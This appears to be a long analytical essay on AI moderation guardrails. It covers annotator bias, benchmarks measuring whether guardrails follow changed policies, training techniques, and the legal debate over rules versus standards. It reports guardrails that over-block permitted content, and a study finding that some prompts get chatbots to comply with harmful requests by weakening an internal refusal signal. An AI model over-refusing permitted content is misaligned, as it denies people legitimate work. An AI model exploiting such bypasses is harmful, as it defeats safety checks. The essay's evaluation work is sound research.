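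Annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied. If the guidelines count both threats and slurs as hateful, for example, a post labeled "hateful" could contain either. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guideline along with the label. This would make it easier to swap policies. If an operator later decided to allow slurs in quotations, its team could review only the posts that the change might affect.

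When annotators use their own views, their backgrounds affect how they label. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Across eight countries, people differed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country they considered support for mass murder very harmful. Background therefore seems to matter much more for some categories than for others.

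A majority vote can hide disagreement between groups of annotators. Suppose 60% of younger annotators and 40% of older ones would call a comment toxic. If four-fifths of the annotators are young, 56% of them will say "toxic", and that will be the majority label. If four-fifths are older, the share falls to 44% and the label becomes "not toxic", even though neither group's views have changed. The label alone doesn't show how old the annotators were. Reporting the share for each group would avoid the problem, but it takes a lot of annotators. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected ratings from 641 annotators for 15 examples.

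### Moral disapproval

Few people think worse of someone for owning a large dog, but annotators disapprove of many of the posts that a guardrail checks. Their disapproval might affect what they think happened or whether they think it broke a rule.

In 2014 the psychologists Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward argued that people see victims even in supposedly harmless wrongs. On their account, seeing an act as immoral automatically leads people to see it as harmful. Others, including Jonathan Haidt, think people often condemn acts such as consensual incest without having any victim in mind. People may also just not believe a story in which nobody gets hurt, which would be a doubt about the facts. If Gray, Schein and Ward are right, asking annotators "Does this cause harm?" is a poor way to identify harm independently of what they would forbid.

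*Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* suggests that jurors may be more likely to think a defendant intended an act if the act is particularly terrible. This is also a worry for some guardrail attributes, such as whether a fake product is meant to deceive, because they require a judgment about intention.

The best evidence about rules comes from *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023), which reports six experiments with 2,473 participants. In one example, a nuclear power plant has the rule "Access for trained personnel only". In one version, the rule is meant to prevent accidents, and a research assistant who has forgotten their training enters the control room. In the other, the rule is meant to keep inhumane research secret, and a human rights activist completes the training and enters. Both people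 comply with the text of the rule but defeat its purpose.

The first experiment used four such rules. The participants, 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland, rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule. Violating the rule's text had the largest effect on the ratings. Defeating a good purpose raised them by about two points, but defeating a bad purpose raised them by only 0.35, which wasn't statistically significant. If the students had only been working out what the rule-maker wanted, a bad purpose should have counted as much as a good one. Their own moral views seem to have influenced whether they thought someone had broken the rule, even though the story gave them all the facts.

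The role of disapproval is less certain. Flanagan and colleagues found that students who thought someone had done "a bad thing" were also more likely to say that the person broke the rule, and that this accounted for the difference between good and bad purposes. But the students gave their moral ratings after deciding who had broken the rules, so their verdicts could have affected their disapproval. Kara-Yakoubian and her colleagues found such an effect in experiments reported in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (2026), where people judged the same act more wrong when told it was illegal. This possibility doesn't undermine the main result, because Flanagan and colleagues randomly assigned students to read about good or bad purposes.

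In later experiments, people followed the text of a rule less closely when they had to answer quickly than when they had to wait before answering. Annotators who earn a few cents per item have good reason to hurry, so paying them to slow down might bring their labels closer to the written guideline.

Disapproving of someone seems to make people more willing to find violations, whereas knowing about a code made them less willing in Balagopalan's study. Both could be true if annotators give the benefit of the doubt mainly to people they don't blame. That might explain why the gap was smaller for comments, some of which were racist or threatening, than for dogs, but nobody has tested this. The gap for clothes was also small, which doesn't fit this explanation, since wearing shorts is not very blameworthy.

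*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that language models' judgments about rule violations depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, and tracked people's judgments, even when the researchers changed the system prompt or the rating scale. Using a model instead of a crowd worker therefore doesn't guarantee a literal reading of the rule.

### Predicting a decision and making one

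*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications who differ in characteristics such as race, gender and class. Language models answer two questions about each scenario. The descriptive question is what is likely to happen to each person in the real world, and the normative question is what should happen. The researchers, who work at Amazon, consider equal treatment the right answer to the normative question, but acknowledge that some theories of justice would favour the disadvantaged person.

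They measure how often a model treats the two people equally under each question, and subtract:

$$\text{NDS}=\text{NER}-\text{NLR}$$

NER is the share of equal answers to the normative question, and NLR is the share of equal answers to the descriptive question. NDS stands for "normative–descriptive separation". A model that always recommends equal treatment but always predicts discrimination has an NDS of 1. A model that gives equal answers to both questions has an NDS of 0, even if all its recommendations are fair.

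The results for the content moderation scenarios were:

| Model | Equal when deciding | Equal when predicting | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.19 | +0.80 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.99 | 0.27 | +0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.28 | +0.72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.94 | 0.60 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.78 | +0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | +0.01 |

All six models nearly always recommended equal treatment, so the differences in NDS come almost entirely from their predictions. GPT-5.5 hardly ever predicted unequal treatment. That could be a failure to describe discrimination or a reasonable refusal to guess, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

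The scores also depend on wording. With a simplified prompt and 20 moderation scenarios, deleting the word "likely" from the descriptive question reduced Claude Opus 4.6's NDS from 0.90 to 0.25, and GPT-OSS 120B's from 0.90 to 0.15. The rest of the question still mentioned the real world, but apparently the models often didn't treat it as a request for a prediction.

The benchmark's descriptive question is about predicting what a platform will do with a post, whereas a detection layer reports what the post contains. In the published example of a moderation scenario, the two people are moderators with identical training, not the users who posted the content. Each reviews a post with swimwear photographs that the platform's policy explicitly allows. A model that predicts different outcomes is therefore predicting that a white upper-class moderator and a Black working-class one will handle similar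 posts differently.

The benchmark does show that some models can distinguish predicting what people will do from recommending what to do, which is the distinction Delphi's makers needed when they called its answers descriptive. Repeating Balagopalan's experiment on a guardrail would instead require two separate prompts, the first asking whether a comment contains obscene language, without mentioning any rule, and the second asking whether the same comment breaks a rule against obscene language.

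## Whether guardrail models change their verdict when only the policy changes

Policy flips directly test whether a guardrail follows the policy in its prompt. They pair the same content with two policies that require different verdicts, so a guardrail that consistently gets both right must be using the policy.

Suppose a guardrail blocks the lit cigarette under both the family-friendly policy and the permissive regional one. The most likely explanation is that it learned in training to treat such pictures as unsafe, and this built-in verdict overrides the policy in the prompt. But it may instead have mistaken the cigarette for a hard drug, which both policies forbid, or failed to follow a long prompt. One failed pair isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A built-in verdict becomes much more plausible if the guardrail fails on hundreds of pairs, including many with objects it recognises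 easily.

A guardrail that changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes follows the policy, but its detection of harm may still be biased. A guardrail that classifies any criticism of a religion as hate speech can still return "unsafe" under a policy that blocks hate speech and "safe" under one that allows it. In PolicyShiftBench, a guardrail with the same bias as the three models that supplied the attributes would score better than one without that bias.

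### The Policy Shift Score

PolicyShiftBench pairs each of its 265 images with about 7.5 different sets of policies on average. Song and colleagues measure flipping with the Policy Shift Score (PSS). They group the cases that share an image and a risk category, then list every pair in the group whose correct verdicts differ. A model gets credit for a pair only if both of its verdicts are right:

$$\text{PSS}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{\text{pairs in group } g \text{ with both verdicts right}}{\text{all pairs in group } g}$$

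where $G$ is the number of groups that contain at least one such pair. Suppose two policies allow an image and three block it, which makes six pairs. A model that correctly passes the image under both permissive policies but blocks it under only one of the strict ones gets three of the five verdicts right. It gets both sides right in only two of the six pairs, so its score for that image is 33%.

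Half of the cases should be blocked, so the scores of some very crude strategies are easy to calculate. The table compares these scores with those of the real models.

| Model or strategy | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
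| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B is a guardrail model for images and text that writes out its reasoning. Song and colleagues interpret its results to mean that the model can often recognise risky content but doesn't adjust to the policy. They are right that it doesn't adjust, but an F1 of 59.2 is poor evidence that it can recognise risky content, since a model that blocked everything would score higher.

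Accuracy and PSS are more informative together. GuardReasoner's accuracy is 52.2%, close to the 50% that a model would get by giving the same verdict on both sides of every pair. Its PSS is far below the 25 expected from random guessing, so it isn't guessing. Its verdict depends almost entirely on the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6's PSS is also below 25, but by much less.

The policy has little effect on the verdicts of either GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which is too strict, or Meta's Llama Guard 4, which is too lenient. On the half of the benchmark with familiar policies, their accuracy and F1 scores imply that GuardReasoner-VL-3B blocked about four-fifths of the cases and Llama Guard 4 less than a fifth.

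Larger models do better. In the Qwen2.5-VL family of general-purpose models, the PSS rises from 4.8 with 7 billion parameters to 27.4 with 72 billion. Reasoning before answering also helps some models. It raises the PSS of Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8, but increases the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. Developers have since released models stronger than any of these, and the newer models may well change their verdicts more reliably when the policy changes.

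Song and colleagues don't give a PSS for the human reviewers. The reviewers were right about 89% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, their PSS would be about $0.89^2\approx 79\%$. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's PSS is not very far below that.

### A policy that reverses the usual rule

PolicyShiftGuard scores lower on policies it hasn't seen than its average suggests. Half of the benchmark uses 16 policies the model was trained on, and the other half uses 12 new ones. On the new policies, its PSS falls only slightly, from 73.8 to 70.4, but its F1 falls from 86.8 to 67.0. Gemini 3 Flash Preview has a higher F1 on the new policies (74.2) but a lower PSS (55.9).

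One new policy accounts for much of the difference. It is for a bank's identity checks, where customers should upload a passport, bank card or similar document, so it blocks any image without one, such as a holiday photo. PolicyShiftGuard-7B gets 15.3% of the new privacy cases right, compared with 92.0% for Gemini.

This is much worse than chance, probably because of the policies used in training. All four privacy policies that PolicyShiftGuard trained on block identity documents, and none blocks a picture for lacking one. The model learned to adjust its verdict on faces, license plates and QR codes, where the training policies differed, but nothing in those policies taught it that a policy might block a landscape.

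The PSS barely reflects this failure. The new half contains only one privacy policy, so the privacy policy never changes within a pair. A model can therefore have a good PSS while failing completely on a policy that reverses the usual rule.

### Training on changed policies

PolicyShiftGuard learned to flip in two stages. In the first, it trained on images with full sets of policies, whose order and labels varied so that it couldn't rely on their position in the prompt. The second stage used 1,908 pairs, each with the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that allows it. The ordinary training loss rewards the right answer to each prompt separately. Song and colleagues added a loss that compares the two:

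$$L_{\text{pair}}=\max\bigl(0,\; m-[s_{\text{block}}-s_{\text{allow}}]\bigr)$$

Here $s_{\text{block}}$ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, $s_{\text{allow}}$ is its score under the allowing policy, and $m$ is the target gap between them. Suppose $m=1$. If an alarming photograph gets scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the gap is only 0.2 and the loss is 0.8. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5, which exceeds the target, so the loss is zero.

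The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If something about the photograph raises both scores by the same amount, the loss stays the same, so the model can reduce it only by responding to the difference between the policies.

After the first stage of training, the 7B model has an average F1 of 72.9 and the 3B model 65.8. Training on the pairs and comparing them with the pair loss raises these scores to 76.9 and 66.7. Without the pair loss, training on the pairs lowers them to 59.2 and 56.1.

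The second stage raised the 7B model's PSS on new policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. The model seems to have memorized some of the familiar policies in the first stage and learned to rely more on reading the policies in the second.

*YuFeng-XGuard* used a second pass to check labels from counterfactual rules, which are rules written to give a text a particular verdict. A language model that writes a rule and applies it at the same time may invent a justification for a badly written rule. In the second pass, the model therefore applied the rule again, seeing only the text and the rule, and another model checked the result. *YuFeng-XGuard* discarded examples on which the two models disagreed. This should make the labels more reliable, but no training loss directly compared two verdicts on the same text.

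### Adding rules and changing categories

Alibaba's team tested the result in two ways. In the first, an online shop adds new rules, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. In the second, an operator widens or narrows one of the built-in categories. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the model flags.

| Model | Added rules: precision | Added rules: recall | Changed categories: precision | Changed categories: recall |
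|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

When rules are added, the models mostly err by missing violations. When categories are changed, most of the models catch nearly all the violations but also flag a lot of permitted content. Permitting may be harder for them than prohibiting, because narrowing a category means allowing what the model has learned to block.

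The published results don't establish this. They omit the size of both tests and how many of the changed categories were widened or narrowed. The false alarms could come from the model applying narrowed categories as broadly as before, or from it stretching widened ones beyond their new limits.

On the second test, Qwen3-32B without reasoning correctly flags 95 of every 100 violations. Its precision is 0.50, so it also wrongly flags about 95 permitted items, and the test must contain at least that many per 100 violations. YuFeng-XGuard wrongly flags about 48 permitted items per 100 violations. If the test has 100 permitted items per 100 violations, YuFeng-XGuard blocks nearly half of what it should allow, but if it has 300, the share is only 16%. Blocking half would make the guardrail nearly useless for permitting things, while 16% might be tolerable.

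The first test's high precision could also be due to a high proportion of violations among its items. If 95% of the items were violations, a model that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.95.

Two published examples illustrate both kinds of mistake. In one, an operator widens the pornography category to cover suggestive descriptions of innocent body parts that use more than three adjectives. The model flags a sentence about fingers tracing a collarbone, with a confidence of 0.90. Its explanation gives the number of adjectives describing the collarbone as four, but lists five, three of which describe the fingers. Whether the sentence breaks the rule depends on whether the adjectives for both body parts count together, which the explanation doesn't address.

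Another operator narrows the terrorism category to open glorification of the leaders of certain listed organisations. The model correctly labels a text "safe" when it expresses sympathy for an armed group without praising any leader. Its confidence in that label is only 0.45, so the rule seems to have barely overridden the text's usual classification.

### Results by direction of change

*SingGuard* provides better evidence about direction because it tests changing policies on four groups of 500 cases. Overall accuracy is 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, and 0.7415 for SingGuard in its slow mode, which checks the content against each rule in writing.

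| Usual verdict | Correct verdict under the test policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |

All of SingGuard's improvement comes from content it should block. It does slightly worse than Qwen3-VL-8B on content it should allow, though differences this small could be chance. SingGuard is also more reliable at permitting content that is usually forbidden than at forbidding content that is usually permitted, whereas Alibaba's second test seemed to suggest the opposite.

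This may be partly because the two tests involve different kinds of permission. In Ant Group's test, content that is usually unsafe becomes safe because no rule in the prompt covers it. In Alibaba's test, the operator narrows a category that the prompt still names, so the model has to notice that the text falls outside the new definition. Ignoring an absent rule may be easier than applying an exception. Content is also permitted only if it breaks none of the rules, so a long policy gives a model more chances to block something by mistake.

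SingGuard's performance also still depends on the content's usual verdict. In both groups that should be blocked, the prompt contains exactly one new rule that applies, along with a few that don't. The task is the same in both, but SingGuard does 18.8 points better when the content is usually judged unsafe. In the two groups that should be allowed, no rule applies, and SingGuard does 19.4 points better when the content is usually judged safe.

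For Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, these gaps are 14.4 and 20.6 points, about the same as SingGuard's. SingGuard is better at finding violations, but it favors the usual verdict about as strongly as Qwen3-VL-8B does. The gaps therefore suggest that SingGuard still relies on its training taxonomy, although Ant Group's team presents its higher accuracy as evidence that it follows the active rules instead.

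This comparison is imperfect because the four groups contain different content and different rules. A rule that forbids something ordinary might be harder to understand than one that forbids something shocking. Showing each item under both kinds of policy and scoring the pairs, as in PolicyShiftBench, would be a much better test.

### Whether reasoning helps

SingGuard gives a quick "safe" or "unsafe" before it reasons. The Ant Group team noticed that the reasoning may simply rationalise that first word rather than help the model follow a new policy. They therefore excluded the first word from the reinforcement learning updates but still rewarded a correct final answer.

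Reasoning improved accuracy modestly. Slow mode raised accuracy from 68.0% to 72.2% on usually unsafe content that the policy allows, and from 54.2% to 57.0% on usually safe content that the policy forbids. Slow mode took 7.28 seconds per item, compared with 0.43 for fast mode. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when the first verdict is uncertain, had nearly the same overall accuracy as slow mode (73.83%) and took 0.67 seconds per item.

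Reasoning made PolicyShiftGuard perform worse. The 7B version that reasons has an average F1 of 64.6, compared with 76.9 for the version that answers directly. Reasoning may not explain all of the difference, because only the direct version used the pair loss in the second stage of training. But the direct version was already 8.9 points ahead after the first stage.

### Specialised guardrails and unfamiliar rules

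Training a guardrail on one set of policies can make it worse at following others. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, compared five guardrails with the general-purpose models they were built from. On 2,333 prompts about risks in financial services, four of the five did worse than their original models. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, had an F1 of 65, compared with 81 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only the smallest Llama Guard did better, with 58 compared with 54 for its original model.

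Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 55% of violations, compared with 83% for the original model, and its flags were no more accurate. It seems to treat a risk outside its usual taxonomy as safe, even when the policy in the prompt describes that risk. The models that Liu and colleagues examined did worst on the rules least like the familiar ones. On average, they missed 57% of violations of a rule about impartiality in financial services, but only 17% of those involving personal data.

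To fix this, they change the policies during training in two ways. They delete one to five risk categories from the policy at random, so the guardrail has to check which ones remain. They also have a language model rewrite the rules so that a harmless query becomes a violation.

| Training of Llama 3.2 1B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| With deleted categories | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
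| With rewritten rules | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With both | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

When trained with rewritten rules alone, the guardrail flagged everything in the financial test, because the rewriting only changed labels from "safe" to "unsafe". Liu and colleagues didn't attempt the reverse, since a harmful query may break several rules at once, and a language model would have to rewrite all of them correctly to make the query acceptable. Even when they deleted categories, they kept at least one that a harmful query violated. The training therefore never taught the guardrail that a policy can allow something usually considered harmful.

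The combined method works well for the Llama model, which has an F1 of 0.54 without guardrail training. Gemma 2 2B has an F1 of 0.80 with the method, compared with 0.75 after ordinary training and 0.81 without guardrail training. For Gemma, the method mostly recovered the performance lost in ordinary training.

Training on pairs seems to carry over, at least partly, to other tests. Song and colleagues ran SafeEditBench, a benchmark with 601 test items and five policies from the team that made the guardrail SafeGuard-VL. Measured by F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, SafeGuard-VL scored 45.6 and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 61.7. It is clearly better than its base model at applying policies written by other people, but it is still far from reliable.

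### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

These tests only measure verdicts, so they can't show whether a model first forms a view of the content and then applies the policy to it. Research on chatbots' internal workings provides some indirect evidence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the internal signal for whether a request is harmful differs from the signal for whether the chatbot will refuse it. Some prompts that get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal.

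This is encouraging for people who want to separate detection from policy, because it suggests that a network can represent a request as harmful without that determining what it does. But even if the signal for harmfulness is separate from refusal, it may not be neutral. The chatbot learned what counts as harmful from training that included other people's judgments, and the signal could reflect them.

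Refusing a request is different from applying an operator's policy. A closer test would measure the harmfulness signal inside a guardrail as it classifies the same post under two policies. If the signal stayed the same while the verdict flipped, the guardrail would have something like a detection layer that doesn't depend on the policy, even though it outputs only a verdict. If the signal changed along with the policy, the guardrail would follow the policy without such a layer.

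## Whether a policy written as a standard can be swapped like a rule

PolicyShiftBench's policies mostly forbid things that are visible in a picture, such as cigarettes or license plates. Operators also often write exceptions such as "unless there is a legitimate educational purpose", which depend on something that isn't visible. In legal terms, a ban on pictures of cigarettes is a rule, because its author decided in advance what it covers. The educational exception is a standard, because whoever applies it has to decide what it covers in each case.

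An operator can replace one rule with another without changing the detector, if the detector reports the facts the new rule depends on. It is less obvious whether this works for standards. Lawyers have long argued about when to use rules and when to use standards, and their favourite example is a pair of cases about railroad crossings.

### Goodman and Pokora

In 1881 Oliver Wendell Holmes thought judges could tell juries in advance what follows from any set of facts. He tried to do this for drivers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927).

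Nathan Goodman was driving a truck in daylight toward a crossing he knew well. A railroad building blocked his view of the track until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had slowed to 5 or 6 miles an hour, but a train going at least 60 hit and killed him. His widow's lawyers argued that he had only a second and a half to react, and she won at trial.

Holmes, writing for the Court, reversed the judgment. A driver who can't "be sure" in any other way that no train is close has to stop, climb out and look. One who just trusts that he would have heard a train takes that risk himself. Holmes accepted that juries usually decide whether someone took due care. But he thought that a clear standard of conduct should be "laid down once for all by the Courts". (He used the word "standard", but lawyers would now call his requirement a rule.)

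The requirement lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped his truck before a crossing with four tracks. Boxcars on the nearest track hid the main line. He looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on. A passenger train hit him. The lower courts ruled against him because of *Goodman*. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury should decide whether he had been careless.

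Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out to look is uncommon, often futile and sometimes dangerous. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so it could appear just as the driver turns back to his truck. Pokora would also have had to leave the truck somewhere, possibly on a track where a locomotive could push the boxcars into it. Cardozo thought that Goodman's widow had rightly lost, since Goodman had 18 feet in which he could plainly see the train, but he objected to making every driver take a precaution that drivers don't ordinarily take.

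Holmes's rule wasn't purely factual, because someone has to judge whether a driver could "be sure". The Pennsylvania rule, which Cardozo mentions, comes much closer: every driver must stop at every crossing, however clear the view. A camera could be used to check whether a driver stopped, but to check whether Pokora was careful, someone would first have to decide what a careful driver does when boxcars block the view.

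### Why rules cover too much or too little

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why Holmes ran into trouble. Every rule has a part that specifies when it applies, which Schauer calls its factual predicate. In one of his examples, a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The predicate, "is a dog", fits that purpose only roughly. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in a screaming child.

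Telling the waiter to turn away anyone or anything that would annoy the customers would avoid both mistakes. But then the waiter would be applying the purpose directly, and the ban on dogs would make no difference. For Schauer, treating something as a rule means following it even in some cases where doing so doesn't serve its purpose. Rules are therefore normally over- and under-inclusive, although a better predicate can reduce both problems.

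A detection layer can look for factual predicates, such as the presence of a dog, a cigarette or a stopped truck, without any information about the purpose of the rule.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a matter of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas courts give a standard its content afterwards. He treats a law's level of detail as a separate question. A rule can have many exceptions, and an official can apply a standard crudely, so it is a mistake to compare a simple rule with a carefully applied standard and attribute the difference to rules in general.

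Timing affects costs because a lawmaker works out a rule once, while somebody has to work out a standard again in every case. If $W$ is the cost of writing a norm, $a$ is the cost of applying it to one case, and $n$ is the number of cases, the rule is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{W_{\text{rule}}-W_{\text{standard}}}{a_{\text{standard}}-a_{\text{rule}}}$$

Suppose a moderation rule costs \$20,000 to research and write and 10 cents to apply to a post. A standard on the same subject costs \$2,000 to write but \$1 to apply, because a moderator has to think about each post. The two cost the same at $18{,}000/0.90=20{,}000$ posts. A forum that gets 500 such posts a year would pay \$20,050 for the rule in its first year and \$2,500 for the standard. A social network that gets a million would pay \$120,000 for the rule and just over \$1 million for the standard.

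Kaplow also considers the burden on people who want to obey. They can look up a rule, but under a standard they have to guess what someone else will later consider reasonable.

Other legal scholars think the choice between rules and standards reflects values as well as costs. Duncan Kennedy argued in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) that a preference for rules tends to go with individualism, roughly the view that people should look after themselves and take the consequences. He associated standards with altruism, the view that people owe each other some sharing and sacrifice. The crossing cases fit this well. Holmes wrote that a driver "must stop for the train, not the train stop for him." Cardozo pointed out that Pokora could reasonably expect the railroad to sound a bell or whistle, and that it had further duties if it knew something on its tracks was blocking people's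 view.

Kathleen Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) adds that defenders of rules and defenders of standards both appeal to fairness. A rule gives the same treatment to everyone who meets the same description, while a standard can give it to people who are alike in the ways that matter, even if their descriptions differ. So a builder that supports only rules because they are easier to swap is also making a choice about fairness, probably without intending to.

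### Why a fixed detector needs a settled standard

The argument that standards can't be swapped like rules goes as follows.

1. A rule applies when certain facts are present, and its author can list those facts before seeing any content.
2. A detector can report those facts whatever the operator then does about them.
3. A standard comes without such a list. Someone has to decide, for each post, whether its purpose is legitimate.
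4. A fixed detector answers only the questions that its builder has chosen. If one of them is "Is there a legitimate educational purpose?", then the builder has decided what counts as legitimate, through a definition or through training labels. If none of them is, the operator has to specify which of the reported facts make a purpose legitimate, and by doing so it writes a rule.
5. A fixed detector can therefore serve a standard only if someone has already settled what the standard means.

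This argument doesn't depend on McDowell's claim that thick words have no neutral equivalents. Even if some list of plain facts matched "legitimate" perfectly, someone would still have to find the list and decide it was the right one.

The difference is easiest to see with one policy written both ways. Suppose a video site gets posts that explain how to open locks without a key. Its detector reports whether a post gives usable steps, whether the account belongs to a licensed locksmith, and whether it belongs to a school. The site could write a rule:

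> Block posts that give steps for opening a lock without its key, unless the account belongs to a licensed locksmith or a school.

Or it could write a standard:

> Block posts that give steps for opening a lock without its key, unless there is a legitimate educational purpose.

All four of the posts below give usable steps.

| Post | Account | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locksmith teaches apprentices to open a jammed door | Locksmith | Allow | Allow |
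| A hobbyist clamps his own padlock to a bench and picks it | Unverified | Block | Allow, if a hobby counts as education |
| A locksmith explains how to get into his ex-wife's flat | Locksmith | Allow | Block |
| An anonymous poster, under the heading "for education only", explains how to open the locks on a city's hire bikes | Unverified | Block | Unclear |

The rule needs no judgment when a post arrives, because its author already judged that a license is a good enough sign of a legitimate purpose. That works out badly for the hobbyist, whose post is blocked, and for the ex-wife. Under the standard, someone has to judge each post. Almost everyone would agree about the two locksmiths. The decision on the hobbyist's post depends on whether learning to pick locks for fun is a legitimate kind of education. The decision on the hire bike post depends on whether the heading is sincere, and on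 whether sincerity matters when thieves can read the steps too.

The site could improve the rule by having the detector also report whether a post targets a particular person's home and whether the lock belongs to the poster. This would fix both of the rule's bad results. The improved rule might well work better in practice than the standard, if the people applying the standard are in a hurry. But somebody added each new fact because they decided that it bears on legitimacy. The next post might come from a journalist who opens the lock on a hire bike to show that the manufacturer ignored a known fault, and the improved rule would block it.

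Suppose a school buys the site and thinks that only lessons in an organised course are legitimate. If the site uses the original rule, the school deletes the exception for locksmiths and leaves the detector alone. If the detector reports "legitimate educational purpose: yes" instead, the school can turn the exception on or off but can't change which purposes count as legitimate. While the exception is on, the hobbyist stays on the site because the detector's builder thought that hobbies count.

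### Letting a model apply the standard

An operator could avoid this by giving a language model both the standard and the post. The model can apply the new owner's idea of legitimacy as soon as the owner writes it down. Using a model this way is also cheap. If applying the standard costs 0.2 cents per post and applying the rule costs 0.1 cents, the break-even point in the earlier example rises from 20,000 posts to 18 million. Cheap models therefore remove much of the economic reason for writing rules, but people who post still have to guess what the model will accept.

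In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that lawmakers would eventually state only a broad objective, and that machines would turn it into specific directives for each situation. A driver approaching a railroad crossing might see just "stop" or "go" on the dashboard. The directive would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* similarly predicts the rise of "computable standards and dynamic rules".

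One way a guardrail could follow this idea is to have a model turn the standard into specific directives before any posts arrive, such as "allow posts about a lock that the poster owns". The operator could read these directives, correct any it disagreed with, and apply them to the findings of a fixed detector. Detection would stay separate from policy, but the operator would be using rules again, and a model would have drafted the decisions about legitimacy.

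Casey and Niblett's prediction also fits driving better than education. A machine can estimate how a speed affects deaths and delays, and once lawmakers decide how much delay to accept to save a life, the right speed follows. Nothing similar can be measured to decide whether lock-picking is worth learning.

The model could instead apply the standard to each post directly, as a guardrail with the policy in its prompt does, but this combines detection and policy in a single step. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Either answer would be of little use to another insurer whose policy covered "recreational structures". That insurer would want to know what the workers dug up and what they installed.

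A better way to keep detection separate from policy is to have the detector predict what people would think. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) asks whether AI can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness. If a detector could predict that 70% of adults would consider the hobbyist's purpose legitimate, and 35% the purpose of the post on hire bikes, each operator could choose its own cut-off. This would work even for a policy written as a standard, because predicting a judgment doesn't require making it, just as a pollster can report disapproval without sharing it.

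Whether it would be enough depends on what the standard is for. Legal scholars disagree about whether the reasonable person describes how people behave, prescribes how they should behave, or does both. Cardozo came close to the descriptive view when he said that courts take standards of prudent conduct from "the facts of life". Judge Learned Hand rejected that view in a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radios. He accepted that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but denied that common practice ever defines what is reasonable, so a whole industry could be careless. If a school wants "legitimate" to mean what its teachers think after some reflection, a survey of adults measures something else, however accurate it is. The school could ask for a survey of teachers instead, but that requires collecting new data, which is a change to detection.

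### How models apply rules and standards

Experiments on judges suggest that changing a standard on paper may not change many decisions. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) asked US federal judges to decide which place's law should govern a dispute. Some had to apply the traditional rule, which selects the law of the place where the wrong occurred, and others the modern standard, which selects the law of the place with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

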